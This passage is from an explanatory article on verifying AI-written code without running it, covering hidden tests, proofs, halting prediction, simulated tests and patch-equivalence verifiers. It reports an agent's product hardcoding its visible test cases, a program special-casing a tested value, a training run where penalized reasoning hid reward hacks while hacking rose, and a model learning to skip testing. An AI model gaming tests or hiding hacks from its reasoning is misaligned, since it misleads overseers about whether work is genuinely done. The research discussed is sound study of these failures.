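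Existing tests seem to be better evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B had passed a test of its choice. The agent's patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time if it had run the file that holds them, and 60% of the time if it had run other project tests or only its own script. The 28% that failed after it ran that file presumably did so because the agent's copy didn't yet contain the hidden tests.

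The gap between visible and hidden cases can be far larger. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build other agents, such as ones that translate scientific PDFs or repair software. In the tasks that started from nothing, the coding agent had a written requirement and two visible example cases, and could submit its work for scoring on those cases during development. The researchers ran the finished product on six hidden cases, and another model graded the results out of 100 against the requirement. Eleven products scored 90 or more on the visible cases at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One had the two visible cases written into its code.

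Special-casing doesn't explain the whole gap. The hidden cases deliberately covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out, so an incomplete product could fail them without any special-casing. Adding examples didn't reliably help. In tests on two of the tasks, going from no examples to two raised the average score by about 30 points, but going from two to four left one score unchanged and halved the other.

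Wang and colleagues also compared reading the code with running it. They traced 270 hidden runs, of which 58% failed outright, nearly all because the product crashed or ran out of time. When a model reviewed the source code without running it, products that scored zero on the hidden cases got an average of 44.2 for their code, and the rest got 45.8. (These averages leave out the weakest builder, which did worst on both measures.) How complete the code looked therefore gave almost no indication of whether the product worked. The reviewer was scoring general quality, not predicting crashes, so a review aimed at finding crashes might have done better.

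### What a proof adds

A proof covers all inputs at once, as the remark about line 4 does, but a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Before that, someone has to state exactly what the function should do. For a list of whole numbers, the statement might be:

- If x is in the list, the function returns a position i such that numbers[i] = x and numbers[j] ≠ x for every later position j.
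- If x isn't in the list, the function returns −1.

The usual way to prove this is with a loop invariant, a claim that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that after the loop has examined the first k items, r is the last position of x among them, or −1 if x isn't among them.

The corrected function starts with `r = -1`. Before the loop has examined anything, k is 0 and r is −1, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds after k items. The next item is numbers[k]. If it equals x, line 4 sets r to k, which is now the last position of x. Otherwise, r stays the same and is still correct. The invariant therefore holds after k + 1 items, and repeating the argument shows that it holds at the end of the list. The original function lacks the line `r = -1`, so the proof fails at k = 0 because r has no value.

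But a proof of a weaker property could succeed, such as a proof that any value the function returns is the last position of x. The faulty function satisfies this for every list, because it returns a value only if it has found x. A proof checker would rightly accept the proof, and the function would still crash. People who rely on a proof therefore need to check which property it establishes, even if they don't read the proof itself.

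Proofs also rely on the proof checker and on the formal model that represents the program. For instance, a proof about whole numbers doesn't cover lists that contain NaN, a "not a number" value that Python treats as unequal to itself. Less formal arguments, such as the structured certificates researchers have tried for patches, have no proof checker to verify each step.

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu (2026) tested whether simply telling agents to use these techniques improves their results. The agents had to write a decoder for Zstd, a compressed data format, from its published specification. Luu compared 26 prompts. One gave no extra instructions, and others called for property-based testing, fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs) or the proof language Lean 4. Luu ran GPT-5.6 Sol on each prompt at two effort levels, with an average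 of 80 runs per combination, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

No method was far better than the others, and the prompt with no extra instructions did well above average. With formal methods, the agents mostly proved irrelevant properties. With property-based testing, they often checked something trivial or generated random data that the decoder rejected as invalid. In one test of a feature that reads four data streams, an agent supplied four identical streams, so the test couldn't reveal whether the code had mixed them up.

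These results show how one model used the methods when asked, and an expert might get much more out of them. The hidden tests can also miss bugs. Luu once found a data corruption bug in the original Zstd software, which is fairly well tested.

### Why no method works for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. To see why, suppose somebody had written a function `halts(p, q)` that always gives the right answer for program p and input q. Then somebody could also write this:

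```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `contrary` runs with itself as the input, it enters an endless loop if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and skips the loop and stops if `halts` predicts that it won't. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no such `halts` function can exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack, such as correctness. For example, any program P that only computes and has no other effects can be placed in front of the corrected `last_position`, so that P has to finish before the search begins. The combined function is correct if P stops, and otherwise it never returns. A perfect checker for `last_position` functions would therefore solve the halting problem for every such P.

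These theorems don't give real runs an advantage over simulated ones. A real run can show that a program stops, but a program still running after an hour might stop a minute later. The theorems also apply to language models, because these models are algorithms too.

The theorems rule out only a method that handles every program, always answers and is always right. Java's compiler avoids the problem by rejecting some harmless programs, and verification tools do so by sometimes answering "unknown". Many ordinary programs are still easy to judge. For example, the loop in `last_position` runs once for each item, so it stops on any list.

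### Predicting whether programs stop

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models judge whether a program stops on all possible inputs. They used 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification software, and about a third of them run forever on at least one input.

A model earns 2 points for correctly answering that a program always stops, but loses 32 if it gives that answer for a program that can run forever. An answer of "unknown" scores zero, so answering "always stops" gives a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. The researchers had each model answer ten times and counted the answer as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed.

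A model that answers that a program can run forever must also supply a witness, which describes an endless path through the program. Take this invented loop:

```
while x != 0:
    x = x - 2
```

If x starts at 3, it goes to 1, then −1, then −3, and never reaches zero. In the competition, the witness is a graph of program states that contains a cycle. UAutomizer, one of the dedicated verification tools, checked the models' graphs. A correct answer earns 1 point with a valid witness and nothing without one.

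| Model | Competition score | Valid witnesses among correct "can run forever" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 40.7 |
| Code World Model | 3,129 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 546 | 27.3 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind the tool PROTON. UAutomizer, the actual runner-up, scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Code World Model. The unanimous vote made a large difference for the weaker models. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored only 225 when it answered once.

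These are impressive results for models with no special training or prompting for the task. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on programs with ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, and most of its errors involved programs that run several threads at once. All the models did worse on longer programs. Changing the names of functions and variables made no difference, which is some evidence that the models hadn't memorized the answers.

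But GPT-5 gave an invalid witness for nearly three in five of the programs that it correctly said could run forever, even though all of its graphs had the right form. Sultan and colleagues also tried asking for simpler evidence, a condition on the inputs, such as "x is negative or odd" for the invented Python loop. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time and a valid graph 80% of the time. Short programs are easier in both formats, so length probably accounts for some of the invalid graphs in the main test. Models didn't have to give any evidence when they answered that a program always stops, so their points for those answers rest on their judgment alone.

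In *CWM*, the Code World Model's developers report a smaller test, HaltEval-prelim, with 115 Python programs that always stop and 115 that don't. An answer that a program can run forever counted only if the model named an input on which a real run lasted more than five seconds. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both scored 94%. Without it, they scored 37% and 49%, below the 50% they would have got by answering "always stops" every time. Training on traces of finished runs apparently didn't help the Code World Model here, at least without reasoning.

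The developers had expected the task to be harder, and they warn against reading too much into the scores. The programs are small and self-contained, and half can run forever, whereas real software may have a thousand loops that stop for every one that doesn't. At that ratio, a model that classified both kinds correctly 94% of the time would raise about 60 false alarms for each endless loop it found. Running each program on the input the model named would rule out many of these false alarms.

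### Does the reasoning show why the code is as it is?

An argument can be correct even if it played no part in how the model wrote the code. The remark about line 4 of `last_position`, for example, is true regardless of who makes it or why. But readers may want to know how a model arrived at its code, because this could reveal problems that the tests miss. One MBPP program from the first section recognized only the number 383, which was in the tests. If a model wrote in its reasoning that it planned to do this, a reader could reject the program without running it.

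This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes two early studies that gave reasons to doubt this. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

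Reasoning models are more faithful, but not completely. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even on ordinary questions, they too sometimes hid a bias or used plainly illogical steps to simplify a problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Some experimenters test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by giving it a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that did not influence it. The evidence on both sides comes mainly from quiz questions and puzzles, so it is uncertain how far it applies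 to programming.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which the reasoning affected the model's reward, so the model could score lower if it openly discussed a reward hack, a way to score well without doing the task properly. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

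In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was not part of any production model, and other training methods might have a weaker effect. But a reviewer who looked for hacks only in the penalized model's reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the start of training and more than one in three by the end.

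## Can simulated tests replace real ones when choosing and repairing programs?

A model may write ten programs for a problem but can submit only one. If the problem comes with public tests, software can run all ten and keep one that passes, or send a failed program back to the model for repair. In a simulated test, the model predicts what each program would print, and the software compares that prediction with the expected output. Contest problems allow the cleanest comparison of real and simulated tests because each solution is a single file that reads and prints text.

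### Debugging by explanation

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen, Lin and colleagues had models write a program, explain it or write out a trace of it, judge whether it was correct, and rewrite it if not. Programmers sometimes find mistakes in a similar way, by explaining their code aloud to a rubber duck. In some experiments the software also ran the public tests and gave the model the results. In others the program was never run, so the model had only its own simulated run to go by. The table shows GPT-4's success rates on MBPP and on TransCoder, a set of C++ programs to translate into Python.

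| Feedback to GPT-4 | MBPP (%) | TransCoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 72.8 | 77.3 |
| Its own trace, no tests run | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| Real test results | 80.6 | 88.8 |
| Real test results and its own trace | 80.2 | 89.5 |

The simulated traces gave almost half the benefit of real tests on MBPP, but only about a tenth on TransCoder. Without real results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs. Once GPT-4 had the real results, adding its own trace made little difference.

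### Repairing or starting again

A repair takes extra calls to the model, which could instead write new programs from scratch. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared repair using real test results with the same number of independent attempts. On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times that of independent attempts when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failed program once. When it wrote two programs and made up to ten repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97. Repair worked best when there were many different first drafts.

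The models had the most trouble working out why a program had failed. When human programmers explained the fault instead of GPT-4, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A simulated test that supplied only the output would not remove this difficulty, even if it were perfectly accurate.

Showing a small model its failed program can make its retries less successful. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters up to eight retries on a stricter version of MBPP. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the problems on the first attempt, 68.8% with retries that included the failed program and real test results, and 74.9% with retries that only repeated the original prompt. When shown the failed program, the models often wrote nearly the same one again. The disadvantage almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

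Verma found no measurable benefit from showing a model the test results rather than just telling it that the program was wrong. But *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small models, linked successful repairs to facts from real runs. Training can make repair much more effective. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained on repair tasks solved 82.7% of 75 problems within 16 calls when it received feedback from a compiler and a judge, compared with 61.3% when it made 16 independent attempts. The model wrote executable specifications, which state what a correct result must satisfy, so its success may not carry over to ordinary programs.

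### Wrong programs that look right

Simulated tests have to work on wrong programs, and early models found these especially hard to simulate. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, collected programs that were wrong but passed a weak check, such as at least 10% of a problem's tests. One of their tasks was to decide whether any two strings in a list have the same length. A faulty solution, slightly adapted here, is:

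```
def same_length(s):
    for a, b in zip(s, s):
        if len(a) == len(b):
            return True
    return False
```

The call `zip(s, s)` pairs each string with itself, so the function returns `True` for every non-empty list. For ["a", "bb", "ccc"], the correct answer is `False`. A model that predicts the output from the function's name may also answer `False`, and the faulty program then passes the simulated test.

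Gu and colleagues found that models often made this kind of mistake. When a program gave a wrong result, models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted the result a correct program would give, even though they saw only the code and the input, not the problem description. In some cases they predicted the correct program's result more often than the actual one. GPT-4 made the mistake less often.

When the models had to tell correct programs from these faulty ones, most were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 reached about 80%. Models found their own faulty programs no harder to judge than those of other models, so a second opinion from a different model of similar strength would not solve the problem. When the researchers told models only that a program was wrong, repairing it was less likely to succeed in most settings than writing a new one.

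### Simulating a plan before writing the code

Another approach is to simulate the plan before writing any code. *Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which a model writes a plan, follows it through the public tests without running code, and only then writes the program. One problem asks for the k largest numbers of a list in ascending order. The plan is to sort the list in descending order and return the first k numbers in reverse. For [−3, −4, 5] and k = 3, the model writes that sorting gives [5, −3, −4] and reversing gives [−4, −3, 5], which matches the expected output.

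After that, the workflow uses real runs. In the example, the program left out the reversal and failed the public test. The model compared the values from the real run with those it had written for the plan and found the missing step. It miscopied the real output as [5, −4, −3] in its analysis, but the repair was still correct. GPT-3.5 solved 89.0% of HumanEval with this workflow, compared with 77.4% with self-planning and 82.9% with a debugger that also used real runs. These results don't show how much the simulation contributed, because the workflow combines it with several other steps.

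Lee and Huang (2026), in *SolidCoder*, tested the parts of a similar system separately. GPT-4o first traced each new program in writing, and the software then ran the program on further tests. The full system solved 77.0% of 165 contest problems. It solved 69.1% when simulated runs replaced the real ones, and 64.0% when it skipped the written trace. Simulation was therefore useful as an early check, although part of the drop without the trace may come from giving the model one less chance to revise its code.

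### Training a model to simulate its own programs

The models in these early studies had no special training in simulation. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues trained models to simulate programs, then tested whether simulated tests could replace real ones. They started from recorded traces of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest solutions. As with some of the Code World Model's data, another model rewrote the traces in ordinary language, and the researchers kept only the explanations that ended with the right output. This left about 80 million explanations of ordinary functions and 115,000 of contest solutions. One of the paper's samples describes a value as growing by 1 at each step when it stays at 1, but it passed the filter because its final output is correct.

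The models were trained first on the explanations, then with reinforcement learning to predict what a program prints. The reward was +1 for an exact match (with a small tolerance for decimals) and −1 for anything else. In the main experiments, the reinforcement learning also trained them to solve contest problems.

The largest model, a version of the Code World Model, predicted the outputs of its own solutions on two sets of problems, DMC (282 problems from CodeContests) and LCB-IO (287 from LiveCodeBench). It was correct on 80.2% of outputs for DMC and 86.5% for LCB-IO, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the official Code World Model. Training on output prediction alone gave slightly higher scores, 85.0% and 88.6%.

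These averages don't show how well the model simulates wrong programs. The model practiced predicting outputs only on correct solutions, and in the repair experiment on DMC, about two thirds of its first solutions passed all the public tests. A model that always predicted the output of a correct program, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments, could therefore score roughly two thirds without detecting any faults. Checking whether the predictions help to choose and repair programs is a stricter test.

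### Choosing among several programs

To choose a program, the model simulates every candidate on every public test, and the software picks the candidate with the most predicted passes. Written as a formula, the rule is

best(S) = argmax over s in S of Σₜ 1[M(s, inₜ) = outₜ]

S is the set of candidates, inₜ and outₜ are the input and expected output of test t, and M(s, inₜ) is the model's prediction of program s's output on inₜ. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction matches outₜ and 0 otherwise. Ties are broken at random.

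Take the exercise from the first section, the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. Suppose the public tests expect 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1] and 0 for [2, 4]. With accurate predictions, three candidates would score as follows:

| Candidate | [5, 8, 7, 1] | [2, 4] | Predicted passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds odd numbers in even positions | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds all odd numbers | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds all numbers in even positions | 12 | 2 | 1 |

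The rule can work well even with imperfect predictions, depending on the kind of mistakes the model makes. Suppose there are ten candidates and one test, five candidates would really pass, and the model predicts each output correctly 80% of the time. If its mistakes are random wrong values, they will almost never match the expected output. Some good programs will seem to fail, but hardly any bad ones will seem to pass, so the rule will nearly always choose a good one. If the model instead predicts the expected output whenever it is wrong about a bad program, about one bad program will seem to pass for every four good ones, and the rule will choose a good one only about 80% of the time.

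In Maimon and colleagues' results, choosing programs by simulated tests beat a single attempt by 2 to 8 points, although their introduction gives the maximum as 5.5 points. It also beat choosing the shortest response. The loss from using simulated runs instead of real ones, called the simulation gap, was small for the Code World Model and larger for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gap shrank when separate Qwen models wrote and simulated the programs. The Code World Model could also check programs written by Qwen3-32B. It predicted 86.1% of their outputs correctly, and the gap was again small.

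### Repairing a program with simulated feedback

For repair, the model works in a loop:

1. Solve: write a program for the problem.
2. Simulate: for each public test, predict the output from the program and the input alone.
3. Submit or fix: compare the predicted and expected outputs, then either submit the program or write a new one and return to step 2.

Each step has its own prompt, so the model doesn't have the expected output while it simulates the program. The loop allows up to ten programs, but the model used 3.3 turns on average.

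In one example, the task is to decide whether typing a string, but pressing Backspace instead of some of its letters, can produce a second string. The expected answers for four pairs of strings are YES, NO, NO, YES. The model's first program did not account for pressing Backspace when there was nothing to delete. The model simulated this program and correctly predicted that it would print NO four times. It then found the faulty condition, removed it, simulated the new program and submitted it.

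The researchers compared this loop with one that was identical except that it used real test results, and with a version of the model trained to solve problems in a single attempt. The table gives the share of problems each solved, as judged by the private tests.

| Method | DMC (%) | LCB-IO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official Code World Model, one attempt | 49.0 | 57.4 |
| Trained to solve problems, one attempt | 60.8 | 61.0 |
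| Loop with simulated tests | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Loop with real tests | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Using simulated tests instead of real ones lowered the score by only 2.1 points on DMC and 1.5 on LCB-IO, but real tests added only 4.5 and 2.8 points to the single attempt. Simulated tests added 2.4 and 1.3, about half as much.

Even that comparison mixes the effects of feedback and training, because the loop and the single attempt use different models. On DMC, the loop's first programs solved 57.8% of the problems, 3 points fewer than the single-attempt model's. Revision then fixed 10.4% of all cases and broke 5.0%, or about one in twelve of the programs that had been correct. This raised the total to 63.2%.

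The loop also used more computation than a single attempt. The model did better when it wrote ten independent programs and chose one by simulated tests than when it used the loop. Maimon and colleagues suspect that the loop keeps fixing one solution when it should try a different one, much as in Verma's experiments. They point out that the loop can still use less computation than writing ten programs because it often stops early.

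Without the special training, the loop lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by 10.6 points on DMC and 20.1 on LCB-IO, and the official Code World Model's by 4.8 and 7.4. The researchers read the responses and found that the model predicted outputs poorly and ignored the feedback.

### Why tests the model has already seen can help

The public tests were part of the problem description, so the model could have checked its programs against them while writing. Even so, models often submit programs that fail these tests. Qwen3-32B passed all the public tests for 56.3% of the DMC problems in one attempt, and for 79.0% in at least one of ten attempts.

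A separate simulation gives the model another chance to detect the failure. While writing the program, the model may use the tests to find an algorithm but then make a mistake in the code. The simulation prompt contains only the code and the input, so the model has to trace the code as written, with fewer hints about what the program is supposed to do.

Maimon and colleagues also trained and tested a model with the public tests left out of the problem description. It solved noticeably fewer problems, but choosing programs by simulated tests recovered much of the loss. This suggests new tests might be even more useful for checking programs than tests the model has already seen.

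### Where real runs were still necessary

Simulation replaced real runs only after the model was trained. For the training data and rewards, the researchers ran programs to record the traces, discard explanations with wrong outputs and score the model's predictions. If the rewards had been based on the model's own predictions, it could have scored well even when those predictions were wrong. Repair training also used real test results, because the model's early predictions might have been so poor that it learned to ignore them.

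Those real runs can improve a model even if it never simulates a test afterwards. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for predicting the next line, the values of variables and the final output, then trained it to write programs. It averaged 57.1% over nine coding scores, compared with 53.9% for the same model trained only to write programs. This supports the idea that learning to simulate programs helps a model write them. However, no independent team seems to have repeated Maimon and colleagues' tests of choosing and repairing programs.

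Maimon and colleagues say the main limit of simulation is difficult calculations, such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms. Speed is another problem, because predicting what a program prints does not show whether it runs fast enough. The repaired Backspace program, for example, keeps a set of every text that could be on the screen, and this set can nearly double with each letter. A real run on a long string would show whether the program is too slow.

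### When nobody supplies the expected output

Every public test in these experiments came with the correct answer. A model that invents its own test also has to work out the answer, and may get it wrong. Lee and Huang report that *CODESIM* (2025), an earlier system that simulates plans and failed tests, scored 9.3 points lower when tests with model-written answers were added. SolidCoder instead uses property-based tests, which can check, for example, that the output is as long as the input. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) develops another method, which runs several candidate programs on inputs chosen to make their outputs differ. A difference in outputs doesn't show which program is wrong.

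The most recent models can often tell whether a program is correct from the problem and the code alone. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 900 solutions to problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, one third of them correct. Without running anything, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 94.8% correctly on the easier problems and 82.4% on the harder ones. The best model on the harder problems reached 90.8%. Rejecting every program would have scored 67%, and without tools, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than that.

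Deng and colleagues also asked for a counterexample, an input on which a faulty program actually fails. Across this set of programs and another, the Qwen model found one for 16.1% of the faulty programs without tools, 40.6% when it could run code, and 62.7% after further training. When the trained model chose from pools of 64 LiveCodeBench solutions by another Qwen model, its choice was correct 82.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a random choice. A perfect choice would have been correct 86.3% of the time.

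When a program was wrong, the model got most of the training reward only if it found a counterexample. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the model learned to skip testing, and its tool use fell from almost five calls per program to less than one. Its training reward went up, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

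## Can a change to a large codebase be judged without running it?

The programs in those experiments were single files that anyone with the right interpreter could run. Professional programmers mostly change codebases of hundreds or thousands of files. Before they can run such a project's tests, they have to set up an environment consisting of the right version of the programming language, compatible versions of the project's libraries, and any system software those libraries need. Each repository (a project's stored code and history) needs its own environment. Developers often package it as a Docker image, a file from which a computer can start an isolated copy of the setup.

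Many repositories have no working environment. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark built from real projects, attributes this to libraries that have changed or disappeared and to system software missing from the listed requirements. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RAT*, built an agent that sets up environments automatically. On Python repositories it scored 63.2%, roughly the share of usable tests that passed in the environments it built. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, point out that private and older codebases often lack a reproducible environment or a thorough set of tests. If a model could judge a change by reading the code, nobody would have to build the environment.

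### What the verifier has to predict

A patch is a set of edits to an existing codebase, usually written as a list of lines to remove and lines to add. When programmers fix a bug, they often write new tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. These are called fail-to-pass tests. The project's older tests, called pass-to-pass tests, should pass before and after the fix. Benchmarks count a patch as correct if all tests of both kinds pass.

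In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) call two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if every test has the same result with both. This is a much weaker condition than behaving identically on all inputs, which no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs. For instance, if no test uses a negative number, two patches that differ only on negative numbers are equivalent in this sense.

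The definition is useful because benchmarks usually come with a reference patch, the fix that the project's developers wrote. The reference patch passes all the tests, so another patch is equivalent to it exactly when it passes them all too. A verifier that judges equivalence is therefore predicting test results, and even a perfect one would approve a faulty patch if the tests missed the fault.

### A template that demands evidence

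Ugare and Chandra's verifier is a coding agent that can search and read the repository for up to 100 steps. It has none of the project's libraries, so it can't run the project's code or tests, but it may run small scripts of its own to check how Python behaves. The researchers also blocked access to the project's history, where the agent could have looked up the real fix.

They compared two prompts. One let the agent reason freely before it answered yes or no. The other gave it a template to fill in, which they call a semi-formal certificate. Shortened and reworded, it looks like this:

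```
Definition      Equivalent = every test has the same result with both patches
Premises        Patch 1 changes [files] as follows: [...]
                Patch 2 changes [files] as follows: [...]
                The fail-to-pass tests check [...]
For each test   Result with patch 1: [pass/fail], shown by [trace]
                Result with patch 2: [pass/fail], shown by [trace]
                Same result? [yes/no]
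Then either     Counterexample: [a test whose results differ, and why]
or              No counterexample exists, because [...]
Conclusion      [equivalent / not equivalent]
```

An agent that reasons freely can guess what a function does from its name. The template requires a trace, so the agent has to find the function and read it.

Ugare and Chandra illustrate the difference with a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Django did not correctly write years before 1000 with two digits (476 should become "76"). Two agents proposed fixes. Patch 1 made the function return `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and patch 2 made it return `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`.

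Python's built-in `format` function pads 476 to four digits when called as `format(476, "04d")`, giving "0476". The last two characters are "76". Patch 2 uses the remainder after dividing 476 by 100 and also returns "76". With the free prompt, the agent went through this calculation and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

With the template, the agent looked up where `format` was defined. The file that both patches edit defines its own `format` function about 340 lines down. Python looks up a name in the current function, then in the rest of the file, and then among its built-in functions, so patch 1 calls Django's `format`. That function expects a date and reads the "d" in "04d" as the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so the program stops with an `AttributeError`. The test for early years fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2, so the patches are not equivalent.

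In its first answer, the agent simulated the wrong function, though it made no errors in the simulation. Running patch 1 once with Django installed would have exposed the mistake.

### How often the verdicts were right

For the main test, Ugare and Chandra collected 170 pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. They chose hard cases, including patches that looked alike but had different test results. The verifier was Claude Opus 4.5. Judging from the published percentages, 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not.

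| Prompt | All pairs (%) | Equivalent pairs (%) | Different pairs (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 10.1 |
| Template | 88.8 | 93.0 | 82.9 | 28.2 |

The template cut the number of errors from 37 to 19 but took about 2.8 times as many steps. The agent got 15 more of the equivalent pairs right. It got only 3 more right among the 70 pairs with different results, and still called 12 of them equivalent. This kind of error is the more harmful one, because a verifier that makes it accepts a faulty patch.

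In a second test, closer to practical use, the researchers took 200 patches written by an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct, and asked whether each was equivalent to the reference patch.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One call, patches only | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Exploring the repository, free reasoning | 84.5 | 87.0 |
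| Exploring the repository, template | 91.5 | 93.0 |

Measuring only the text similarity between each patch and the reference gave 73%, with a cutoff chosen to suit these same patches. Opus 4.5 did better by exploring the repository than with a single call only when the agent also had the template.

The verifier had the help of the reference patch and the new tests, which normally don't exist when somebody is fixing a bug for the first time. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified are also public, so the model may have seen some of the fixes in training. Ugare and Chandra argue that this would affect all the prompts equally. That would keep the comparison between prompts fair, but prior exposure could still have inflated the 93% figure.

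The remaining errors had three main causes. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did instead of tracing it as instructed. Sometimes it guessed what an outside library's function did from its name because the library's code wasn't available. In other cases it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would detect it.

Ugare and Chandra also tried the template on two other tasks, with mixed results. In the first, the agent had to name the faulty lines behind a failing Java test. With the template, Opus 4.5's top five guesses covered all the faulty regions for 47.8% of 90 bugs, up from 43.3%, while Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how code behaves, the template raised Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0% and made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.5's. One question was whether a check for a missing folder was necessary.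 The agent carefully traced five functions, found a case where the folder could be missing, and wrongly answered yes, because it had overlooked another part of the program that already handled this case. Ugare and Chandra note that longer reasoning can make a wrong answer more confident.

### What 93% accuracy means in use

Half of the 200 patches were correct, but a weak agent working on hard tasks may produce far more bad patches than good ones. Let g be the share of patches that are good, a the chance that the verifier accepts a good patch, and b the chance that it accepts a bad one. Then the share of good patches among those it accepts is

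g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

Suppose the verifier is right about 93% of good patches and 93% of bad ones, and only 20% of patches are good. Out of 1,000 patches, it accepts 186 of the 200 good ones and 56 of the 800 bad ones. About 23% of the 242 patches it accepts are therefore faulty, although it misjudges only 7% of all patches.

| Good patches among all patches | Good patches among those accepted |
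|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 5% | 41% |

The calculation assumes that the verifier recognizes both kinds of patch equally well, but Ugare and Chandra don't give separate figures for the two kinds among the 200 patches. If it accepted 17% of bad patches, in line with its errors on the 170 hard pairs, the 77% would fall to 58%.

Other reviewers instead reject too many correct changes. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Mahmud had 12 models review correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A reviewer that accepted 3.5% of bad patches and rejected 30% of good ones would accept 140 good patches and 28 bad ones out of the same 1,000. About 83% of the accepted patches would be good, but the reviewer would also have rejected 60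 good ones.

### Judging without a reference patch

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, tested Ugare and Chandra's template under harder conditions. The verifier saw the tests but not the reference patch, and the codebases were new enough that the models were unlikely to remember the fixes. One set had 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, most of them for tasks on which agents' patches had received different verdicts. The other had 200 patches from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, with each successful attempt paired with a failed attempt by the same agent. Half the patches in each set were good, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

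He and colleagues also developed their own system, AGINT, which takes the final decision away from the model. In Ugare and Chandra's method, nothing checks that the agent has filled in the template properly. In AGINT, the model submits one entry at a time to an ordinary program, which applies fixed rules:

1. For each test it examines, the model must file an analysis that cites a file and line, and a predicted result. The program checks that the cited line exists.
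2. If the model has recorded that any test will fail, the program refuses a verdict of "accept".
3. If a required analysis is missing, the program refuses any verdict.
4. Before accepting a patch, the model must also argue for the opposite verdict, recheck its least certain prediction, and account for the tests it did not trace.

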